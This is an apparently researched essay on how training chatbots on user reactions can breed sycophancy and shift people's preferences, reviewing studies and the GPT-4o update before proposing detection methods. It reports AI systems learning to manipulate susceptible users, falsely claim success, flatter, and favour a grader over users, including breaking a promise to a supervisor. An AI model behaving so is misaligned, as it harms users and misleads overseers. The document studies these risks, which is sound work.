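| Advice about an action | The user trying something harmful, such as smoking, and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
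| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

The model's replies varied at random, and some were slightly more encouraging than others. The more encouraging replies got better ratings, so the next version produced more of them, and some of its replies were more encouraging still. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme, although nobody had instructed the model to manipulate anyone. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

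In most of these settings, the chatbot could earn high ratings without changing the user. The therapy users already wanted to do something harmful, and the booking users lacked information. Only the advice setting rewarded the chatbot for influencing what the user did next. If its reply led the user to try smoking, the user enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. This resembles a two-turn version of Bob's conspiracy feed, but the researchers wrote the enjoyment into the simulation and acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

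The theory of horizons suggests that longer conversations would give a chatbot more opportunity to benefit from such influence. Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. They attribute the lack of an increase to unstable training. Better methods might produce a different result, but these experiments do not show that they would.

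The researchers then tested the therapy setting with most users giving sensible feedback and as few as 2% rewarding harmful encouragement. The background given to the chatbot implied that these susceptible users were gullible or dependent on it, and that the others were independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and give the others appropriate advice, even when different details distinguished the two groups.

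Behaviour like this is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of conversations involve a susceptible user, someone who reads 100 at random will see two of these on average, but has a 13% chance of seeing none. This chatbot also scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The signs of susceptibility would probably be less clear in real conversations than in these invented backgrounds, which would make targeting harder to learn.

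Attempts to prevent the manipulation had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but raised the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those scores would have thought the chatbot was safer than it was.

Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, though none of the four versions of this filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most plainly harmful replies, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline replies that the filter let through.

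When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning almost never led to a safer reply. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer, so this is weak evidence that the chatbot planned to manipulate anyone.

Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real people give feedback like their simulated susceptible users. That seems plausible, but simulations cannot establish how many people do. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught models to mislead human annotators about the answers to factual and coding questions. Together, the studies make it likely that training can teach a model to win undeserved approval from real people. They do not show that it lastingly changes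 people's standards or values.

### Whether models act on beliefs about their grader

Training makes well-scored replies more common, so a chatbot can learn to say goodbye too often without having any concept of a heart reaction. A more general strategy would be to work out what the scorer will reward in each situation and provide it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training had pushed a model toward this strategy. The scorer in that study, called the grader, was an automated process, not a person.

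They used four saved versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. To change a version's beliefs, they trained copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy might learn that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code while users preferred single ones. Another copy learned the reverse. The researchers then calculated

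gap = share using double quotes when the grader wants them and users don't − share using double quotes when users want them and the grader doesn't.

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. The researchers had to make the two preferences conflict because a model that learned only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' own and follow it for their sake.

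Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Behavior changed much less across versions when the conflict did not involve the grader, which suggests that the model had not merely become better at following whatever instructions the documents contained. The increase in siding with the grader was clear in only two of the four main tests, and results were mixed in the other two.

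The researchers found a larger effect when honesty conflicted with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete its work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewarded finished tasks, compared with 9% if they had described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

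These results concern coding and unreleased versions of o3, and the training did not use user reactions. In tests where serving users conflicted with satisfying the grader, the model increasingly chose to satisfy the grader. If the score came from users' heart reactions, the same tendency might lead a model to pursue hearts even when it judged that something else would be better for users. Højmark and colleagues did not test this, and they warn that a model may behave differently in ordinary conversation.

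### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24, 2025. The company soon found that the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model received with every conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

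According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says the user ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

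The evidence about thumbs ratings is weaker than Meta's evidence about hearts. Meta changed only the weight on the hearts reward, so the differences between its three versions must come from that weight. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and gave no comparison between versions trained with and without the thumbs ratings.

User reactions also influenced which version of the update OpenAI released. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions, narrowed them down to a handful with tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some of ChatGPT's users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version called HH internally and were more likely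 to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to validate people and keep them talking.

This is a real case of the outside selection that Krueger and colleagues simulated with a population of learners. The company was choosing among only a handful of candidates, so the selection was weak, but it still favoured the flattering version despite the main warning the company had.

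Test users had liked HH, but many people complained almost immediately after its release. One possible reason is that flattery is pleasant in a single conversation but looks absurd when people compare their conversations online. The people who complained may also have differed from the average test user, whose clicks and visits OpenAI had counted. OpenAI concluded that its tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy, and promised to block future releases for sycophancy even when user tests looked good.

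The episode is strong evidence that a company's training and testing can produce a chatbot that wins approval by flattering people. OpenAI's accounts contain no measurements of users' standards before and after those few days, so the episode is not evidence that the update changed what people approve of.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The cases were not limited to the April update. They are a serious reason to worry about what a validating chatbot can do to vulnerable people, but we cannot tell from case reports how many of the crises would have happened anyway, or whether training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to them.

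### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Some users found it cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o after some paying subscribers asked for more time to move their work and said they preferred its warmth. When it announced GPT-4o's final retirement, OpenAI (2026) said this feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier tone.

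By the time of that announcement, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, despite further protests.

The protesters had different reasons for objecting. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and 13% described practical dependence on it, for example because the user had built their work around how it behaved. About 6% expressed both. A larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), found that 15% of classifiable posts were mainly about experiences with GPT-4o, and a similar share were mainly about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. So some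 people were objecting to how OpenAI had treated them as well as to losing the model.

Months of warm replies may have made these users want warmth. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial makes this plausible, because people randomly assigned to a companion-like chatbot grew more attached to it. But the protesters had chosen GPT-4o, and many may have liked warm replies from the start. They may also have objected to losing a familiar tool, as people do even when the tool isn't warm.

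They wanted the model that remained available after OpenAI withdrew its April update, not the update itself. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that this model also flattered users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, including the March version that the company restored.

OpenAI acted on this preference, whatever its source, and made later models warmer. The request came from the people most attached to GPT-4o. Users who had found it cloying had little reason to campaign once GPT-5 arrived, so their silence doesn't mean they agreed.

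### Approval and regret among Claude's users

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, compared users' ratings with what happened in their conversations. The researchers used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could disempower users, meaning distort their beliefs, lead them to value judgments that weren't really theirs, or get them to act against their own values. In some, for example, Claude confirmed a user's theory that others were persecuting them, or declared a partner "toxic". In others, it wrote emotional messages that users seemed to send unchanged.

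Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower users got a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it does not arise simply because people rate personal conversations higher than failed attempts at coding.

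The ratings differed when there were signs that the harm had occurred. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs up than average, perhaps because they did not know the beliefs were false. Thumbs up were less common than average among users who seemed to have acted against their values, some of whom had sent a message that Claude wrote and then told it things like "it wasn't me". The method partly explains these lower ratings, because the classifiers often identified such cases by expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to press thumbs up.

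These conversations contain more direct signs of people changing than Meta's or OpenAI's data do. In one group of about 50 cases, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, and some ended relationships or confronted people as a result. But the researchers saw each conversation separately and had no comparison group, so they could not tell what these users would have believed without Claude.

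The study also does not show that training on thumbs ratings made Claude behave this way. To see what training might reward, the researchers tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to pick the best from larger and larger sets of replies. The share of disempowering answers changed little as the sets grew, so the reward model did not favour such answers as users' ratings had, but it did not reliably select against them either.

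The share of rated conversations with disempowering potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the change was gradual, and users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Part of the rise could come from a change in which conversations users rate. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer to report, so personal conversations make up more of the feedback even if their number stays the same.

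### Whether reactions measure satisfaction

Defenders of training on user reactions can reply that hearts and thumbs are mostly reliable signs of whether a chatbot has pleased someone. If people like a cheerful tone, a developer that withholds it puts its own taste above theirs. This argument has some merit. Meta's annotators did not know what ordinary users wanted, some hearts went to answers that users believed were correct, and OpenAI points out that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

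Meta also has evidence that hearts reflect more than a momentary reaction. Han and colleagues looked at how new users reacted on their first day and whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. They controlled for how much people had used the chatbot on the first day.

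These differences are small. If 40% of new users would normally stay, 8% higher odds would raise that to about 42%. The 8% figure is for an increase of 10 percentage points in the rate of hearts, which is very large when users give hearts to about one message in a thousand. The aggressive version raised the rate by only 0.028 percentage points. If hearts are counted per message and the same relationship held for such a small change, the odds of staying would rise by about 0.02%.

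More importantly, the association does not show that earning extra hearts makes people stay. People who like a chatbot probably give more hearts and return more often. A chatbot that earns hearts by saying goodbye may not give anyone another reason to come back. Comparing how many users of each of the three versions stayed would have been a better test, but Han and colleagues do not report that comparison. They call hearts a practical proxy and do not claim to optimize satisfaction directly.

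Even a rise in retention would not show whether people came back because the chatbot solved their problem, because it flattered them or because they had come to depend on it. HH brought users back more often, but OpenAI still decided that releasing it had been a mistake. Some participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial came to want their chatbot more while liking it less.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment. It added that spending less time with ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. But it said OpenAI also pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows they find ChatGPT useful. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that October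 that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

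## How reactivity can be detected

Meta's live test could not show whether its users had changed, because the chatbot's replies had changed too. To detect a change in people, researchers need to hold something else fixed, most easily the answers being judged. If the same people rate the same saved answers differently in June than in January, the difference must come from the people or from how researchers asked for the ratings.

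Health researchers have long faced a similar problem. A patient who rates their quality of life at 6 out of 10 both before and after treatment may have gained nothing, or may feel better but now expect more. These researchers call a change in what people mean by their own ratings a response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term to a 1979 study of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet in interviews they said the programme had helped. The researchers suspected that people had become stricter judges of their own dogmatism. They proposed a "then-test", in which people finish the programme and then also rate how dogmatic they were before it.

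Suppose a user rates a chatbot 6 out of 10 in January and again in June, but says in June that the January version deserved a 4. The ordinary ratings show no change. The then-test suggests that the chatbot improved by 2 points and that the user's standard rose by the same amount.

Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, reviewed 11 methods, including the then-test, and concluded that none was optimal. The then-test depends on memory, since a patient cannot feel last year's pain again, and people who have put effort into something may exaggerate how far they have come. Chatbot developers can avoid much of the memory problem by having users reread old replies.

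### Seven signs and their tests

| Sign | Test | Kind of change it isolates | What else could explain the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rate old items differently | Have the same raters judge saved answers again under the same instructions | Report or judgment change, since the raters are the same | Ordinary inconsistency, memory of the first rating, growing skill |
| Exposed raters diverge from fresh ones | Assign exposure at random, then have both groups judge the same saved answers | Report or judgment change caused by exposure | Unequal dropout, or unexposed raters using similar systems elsewhere |
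| Answers change with the interface | Vary the buttons, wording or order at random | Report change, if people's goals are fixed in advance | The new wording asks a different question, or the display changes opinions |
| Answers change when people learn they are training a system | Tell a random half that a system will learn from their answers | Mainly report change | The notice makes people think harder or feel watched |
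| Effects outlast the system's removal | Withdraw the system and repeat the ratings weeks later | Lasting change, often in judgment | Habit, or use of similar systems |
| Ratings rise while independent outcomes do not | Track something that does not depend on ratings, such as errors in finished work | No single kind | The system exploits a flawed reward model, or the outcome measure is too crude |
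| Effects appear only in a small group | Compare groups that researchers chose in advance | No single kind; the test locates the change | Chance, if researchers check many groups |

### How often people change their answers anyway

People's choices are inconsistent even over a few days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. A developer who finds that a third of old choices have flipped is therefore seeing a normal amount of inconsistency.

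The direction in which choices change is more informative. Random inconsistency should move about as many choices towards warm answers as away from them, whereas a growing preference for warmth should move more towards them. McNemar's test checks for this imbalance by counting only the choices that changed.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) applied the test to two annotators who judged whether phrases in research papers were annoying. Each annotator saw 80 items a second time, hidden among the others. One changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, while the other changed only two, both to "annoying". Neither imbalance was statistically significant, but two changes are too few to be significant because they will go in the same direction half the time by chance. Reaching the usual 5% threshold takes at least six changes, all in the same direction.

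The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for 2026 papers also rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which the annotator labelled on a different day. There were too few hidden repeats to show whether the annotator had changed. Because the items came in random order, such a change would affect all types of paper about equally, so comparisons between types are more reliable than the overall rate.

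Choosing which answers to repeat by their first scores can also create a false sign of reactivity. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. If a developer repeats only the answers that scored 100, the second scores will tend to be lower even if the raters haven't changed. The developer should pick the repeats before seeing any scores.

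Researchers can repeat an item to find answers with no stable opinion behind them, or reword it to find preferences that depend on the phrasing. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, neither check detects raters who consistently apply different meanings of "helpful". If months of using a chatbot led everyone to read "helpful" as "comforting", each rater could still pass a consistency check on any given day. Researchers could detect the shift only by comparing these ratings with the raters' earlier ones or with other people's.

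### A worked comparison on frozen answers

A developer could save pairs of equally accurate answers in which one answer is warmer than the other. It could then randomly assign half of a group of raters to use a warm chatbot for two months, while the other half do not use it. All the raters would judge the saved pairs before and after the two months.

| | Chose the warmer answer before | Chose it after | Change |
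|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed raters | 55% | 66% | +11 points |
| Unexposed raters | 55% | 58% | +3 points |

The estimated effect of exposure is

(66 − 55) − (58 − 55) = 8 percentage points.

The unexposed raters' scores moved by 3 points, perhaps because of practice at rating or something in the news. The calculation assumes that the exposed raters would also have moved by 3 points without the chatbot, which is reasonable because the raters were assigned at random. Comparing only the exposed raters' two scores would have put the chatbot's effect at 11 points.

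The difference between a 58% and a 66% preference for the warmer answer would matter for training. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these preferences correspond to gaps of 0.32 and 0.66 between the two answers' scores. A reward model fitted to the exposed raters would add about twice as much to an answer's score for the extra warmth as one fitted to unexposed raters.

The trial would need to be large to measure this. If each group had 500 raters who made one choice before and one after, and all the choices were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 9 points. If the measured effect were smaller than that, the true effect could be zero. With 2,000 raters per group, the margin would be about 4 points. Having each rater judge more pairs would also help, but ten choices from one person usually provide less information than one choice from each of ten people.

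Dropout could produce the same result. If 55 of 100 exposed raters choose the warmer answer at first, and 17 of the other 45 tire of the chatbot and leave the study, the share choosing the warmer answer rises from 55% to 66% (55 of the remaining 83), although nobody has changed their mind. The developer should therefore keep asking for ratings from people who stop using the chatbot, and compare each person's answers with their own earlier ones.

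The first round of rating may also affect the second, because questionnaires sometimes change the people who fill them in. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021) recommends measuring every group in the same way. If reactions to measurement are a serious concern, researchers can use a Solomon four-group design, which also randomizes who gets the first measurement.

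In the example, half of each group would skip the first round. Suppose 63% of the exposed raters who skipped it choose the warmer answer at the end, compared with 58% of the unexposed raters who skipped it. The effect without a first round is then 5 points. The other 3 points depended on having rated the pairs before, perhaps because the first round taught people to notice warmth. French and colleagues say such reactions are often small enough to ignore, so few trials need four groups.

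They also warn of contamination, in which the comparison group gets some of the treatment. Unexposed raters may use another warm chatbot at home, which would make the estimated effect too small.

Even a perfect version of this trial would not show whether people's judgments changed or only their reports. Exposed raters might like warmth no more than before but vote for it to keep a chatbot they are used to. The developer could tell a random half of each group that their choices will train the next version, and the other half that no system will learn from them. If exposure shifts choices by 8 points in the first half and 1 point in the second, most of the effect is probably tactical. If it shifts them by 8 points in both, a change in judgment is more likely but not certain, because some raters may not believe the promise, and participants in the ultimatum game kept rejecting low offers after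 they had stopped training an AI.

### Comparisons without random assignment

People who choose to use a chatbot a lot differ from people who don't, which makes it hard to tell how the chatbot affects them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) cites a four-week study by Fang and colleagues. The types of chatbot and conversation that the researchers assigned had no significant effect on the outcomes they measured, but people who used the chatbot more did worse. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

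Kirk and colleagues ran a month-long trial of companion-like chatbots and a parallel trial with a single conversation. At the end of each trial, people could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The odds that they did so were twice as high after a month of conversations as after one. This is consistent with growing attachment, but Kirk and colleagues do not treat it as causal. They randomly assigned the chatbot versions in the month-long trial, but did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

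### How long the effect lasts

A test can stop before a temporary effect has faded. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft experiment with about 300,000 users in each group. When people first opened an updated application, one group saw a special page about the changes, while the other saw the regular page with a small notification. The special page reduced views of the regular page, but the difference shrank quickly and was no longer significant by the end of the third week. The paper's method classifies this kind of change over time as user learning, but users may not have learned anything, because the special page appeared only at the first launch.

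To test for lasting change, the developer in the worked example could withdraw the warm chatbot and repeat the ratings the next day and a month later. If the 8-point effect disappeared overnight, raters had probably been comparing each answer with the replies they had just read. An effect that lasted a month would be harder to explain this way, though the raters might have started using another warm chatbot in the meantime.

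### Ratings, outcomes and small groups

Besides people's opinion of the chatbot, Kirk and colleagues measured their mood and emotional health. Companion-like versions left people in a better mood straight after a conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100, but had no detectable effect on emotional health over the month. People found emotional conversations more likeable than political ones at first, but those assigned to emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health.

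A developer who looked only at ratings after each conversation would have missed this. But the gap alone is not evidence of reactivity, because a chatbot can cheer people up every day without improving their lives or changing what they like.

Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, the chatbot learned to target as few as 2% of users. If that share shifted by 50 points and nobody else changed, the average would move by only one point, which the trial in the worked example would not detect. Checking groups of users separately may reveal such effects, but a developer who checks 20 groups at the 5% threshold should expect about one false alarm if nothing has changed. It is therefore better to name the groups in advance.

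Kirk and colleagues' finding that 23% of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less needs similar care. They sorted people into four profiles by whether wanting and liking rose or fell, and random changes in both might have put about a quarter of people in each profile. The comparison between randomly assigned versions of the chatbot is more convincing. For every 23 people assigned to a companion-like version instead of a colder one, about one more person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less (p = 0.025 in a one-sided test).

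### Why accuracy checks miss it

Asking raters to confirm their choices is not a reliable check. In Wu's experiment, 50 people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

People may still have had preferences despite this result. In 69 cases, their reasons described the answer they had originally chosen, although they didn't object to the swap. In 42 cases, the reasons described the answer that replaced it, and in 71 they were too vague to tell. The swap was also harder to spot because the page showed only one answer.

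Wu then tested whether wrong labels would show up in a reward model's accuracy. He trained models on 160,800 comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but in 11% of the test pairs it ranked the two answers differently from a model trained on the original labels. With 30% reversed, accuracy fell by 4.5 points.

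The damage was easier to see when Wu compared a model directly with one trained on the original labels. One such comparison detected the 10% reversal 64% of the time and the 20% reversal every time. But a developer who suspects that raters have changed seldom has a clean model to compare with.

Reactivity would probably be harder to detect than Wu's random reversals. His test labels stayed clean, but developers often take training and test labels from the same people, so both may shift together. Similarly, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) find in theory, in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, that under certain conditions a recommender that assumes fixed preferences can learn users' preferences correctly even as its recommendations shift them.

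Wrong labels did more damage on close comparisons. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in score, the smaller model's preference changed in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the reversed pairs were those with the largest gaps. A slight shift in taste would also affect close choices first. People repeat these choices least reliably, so developers may be tempted to discard them as noise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the clearer preferences, which makes sense for testing models but would remove much of the evidence of a small drift.

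### Comparing a recommender with a random one

The tests so far detect a change after people have used a system. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating the change before a company releases a new recommender.

One method starts with records of what past users saw and chose. Researchers train a neural network to infer each user's current preferences from this history and predict the next choice. They can then simulate a new recommender by having it offer items, using the network to predict which one the user would choose, and adding that choice to the history. Repeating this gives an estimate of how the user's preferences would develop.

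They need a baseline to decide how much of that development to attribute to the recommender, because people's tastes change anyway. They use a recommender that offers items at random, and call the resulting changes natural preference shifts. The training objective then adds together three values for each recommended item:

value to the user now + value to the user as they were at the start + value to the user as they would be after random recommendations.

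A recommender gains little by this measure from making users love something they would not otherwise have wanted. The method therefore penalizes shifts beyond the baseline but does not forbid all change.

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. The table shows the total value of the recommendations under each standard.

| Recommender | Users' current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations | Sum |
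|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender did best by users' current preferences, but its recommendations were worth almost nothing by their initial preferences. The penalty corrected this but reduced the value measured by current preferences from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that earns money from engagement might disagree. The penalized recommenders also achieved a higher sum partly because they were trained to maximize it.

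These figures come from training and testing with the true user model, which no company has. When the researchers used the network's estimates instead, the unpenalized long-horizon recommender got an inflated sum of 8.91, rather than 6.33, but still ranked below the penalized one.

The researchers designed the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender could gain by shifting users' preferences, so their results do not show how often real recommenders do this. The method also requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and real people may change for reasons that their clicks do not reveal. Random recommendations are an imperfect baseline because a stream of random videos would also influence people.

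Random replies would make no sense as a baseline for chatbots. Kanwal and Tran suggest a more general version, in which the designer picks a reference system, compares how preferences develop under it and under the actual system, and limits both the largest single shift and the total shift over time. A plain, unflattering chatbot could serve as the reference, but choosing it would already depend on a view about how chatbots should affect people.

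### A proposed audit of raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for one cause of change, the strain of annotation work. They suggest that raters who see distressing material for long periods may come to favour replies that offer immediate comfort. Reports of such strain come mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot replies.

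Their formula for the effect on the labels is

average preference = p₀ + f × δ.

Here p₀ is the probability that an unstrained rater prefers the comforting reply, f is the share of labels that come from strained raters, and δ is how much strain changes that probability. If p₀ is 50%, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the average probability becomes 53%, and the gap between the reward model's scores for the two replies rises from zero to about 0.12.

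Training can magnify this small gap. Suppose a chatbot starts out giving the two replies equally often, and the penalty for differing from the starting model has a weight of 0.1. The best policy is then to give the comforting reply about 77% of the time.

Shared working conditions also make the shift harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk imagine 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same cluster. These raters' labels would be about as informative as those of 48 independent raters. The average shift would still be 3 points, but the estimate of it would be much less precise.

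The proposal makes five predictions:

1. The longer raters have been exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
2. The comforting style appears most in a model's replies about trauma or loneliness, and least in replies to neutral questions.
3. Models trained by different groups of raters under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
4. When users are distressed, affected models spend more of each reply on validation and less on suggesting help or solutions.
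5. When a prompt falls between a safety concern and a request for support, such as an expression of suicidal thoughts, affected models offer support more often and give fewer stock refusals.

Only the first prediction is directly about raters, and testing it requires data that companies keep private. The other four are about models' replies, which could have the same features because a company chose a warm tone. Even a link between raters' exposure and their choices would not show that the exposure caused the choices if the raters' tasks or instructions had also changed.

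The planned pilot would put 200 prompts to three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available language model, and collect five replies to each. It would check whether the proposed measures of comforting language are reliable and distinguish between kinds of prompt. It could not test the effect of strain on raters, partly because GPT-4o rather than people judged the new comparisons used for Tulu 3's preference training. Nobody has yet tested the proposed audit's central hypothesis.

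### What the data leave out

Most of these tests require records of who gave each label and what that person had seen before. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps, only sometimes identify raters, and usually lack records of their workload and earlier exposure. Ghafouri and colleagues add that widely used datasets rarely have the same person rate the same answer twice. With timestamps alone, a developer might see that labels became warmer in March, but could not tell whether the existing raters had changed or the company had hired new ones.

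For *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues could find the original study's participants again because that study had kept an identifier for each person. They asked for consent to connect the two sets of data. But only 530 of the original 1,500 participants took part, and they may not have been typical.

Simulated raters are a poor substitute for real ones. In the same study, GPT-4o played each participant. It ranked the models in roughly the same order as people did, but it predicted individual judgments much less accurately than people's own repeated answers did. The simulated conversations also developed differently from the real ones. Such a simulation could easily miss a small change in real people's standards, or show one that didn't occur.

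Chatbot companies already hold much of the missing information about their users. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that providers keep most long-term conversation records private, that sharing them could expose personal information, and that people use a chatbot differently when they know someone is recording them. A full history of what each user has read is also far more sensitive than a list of thumbs-up ratings. A developer could record only roughly how much each person had used each version, which interface they saw and what they knew about training, all under a pseudonym. Repeating a small random sample of old comparisons in each round would add little to the cost.

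### Learning or manipulation

Suppose the 8-point effect in the worked example lasts for months, does not depend on what raters are told about training, and appears in a large trial with little dropout. The developer would have good evidence that exposure changed people's judgments. But raters might have learned from the chatbot how much a patient explanation helps, or they might have got used to its praise, and either change would move the ratings in the same direction.

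A further experiment could give some people a warm chatbot that reasons well and others an equally warm one that reasons badly. If only the first group came to prefer warm answers, people were probably responding to something useful that came with the warmth. If both groups changed equally, good reasoning was not the cause. That would not prove manipulation, since people also grow fond of a friend's way of speaking without having reasons for it.

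*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* suggests asking whether users understood the purpose of a recommendation, considered real alternatives, and could decline or revise it. These questions are about how people changed, which a rating does not record. The answers can conflict, as in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, where some people asked for a human, got an AI, and then chose an AI for next time. They had learned from direct experience, but they had not chosen that experience.
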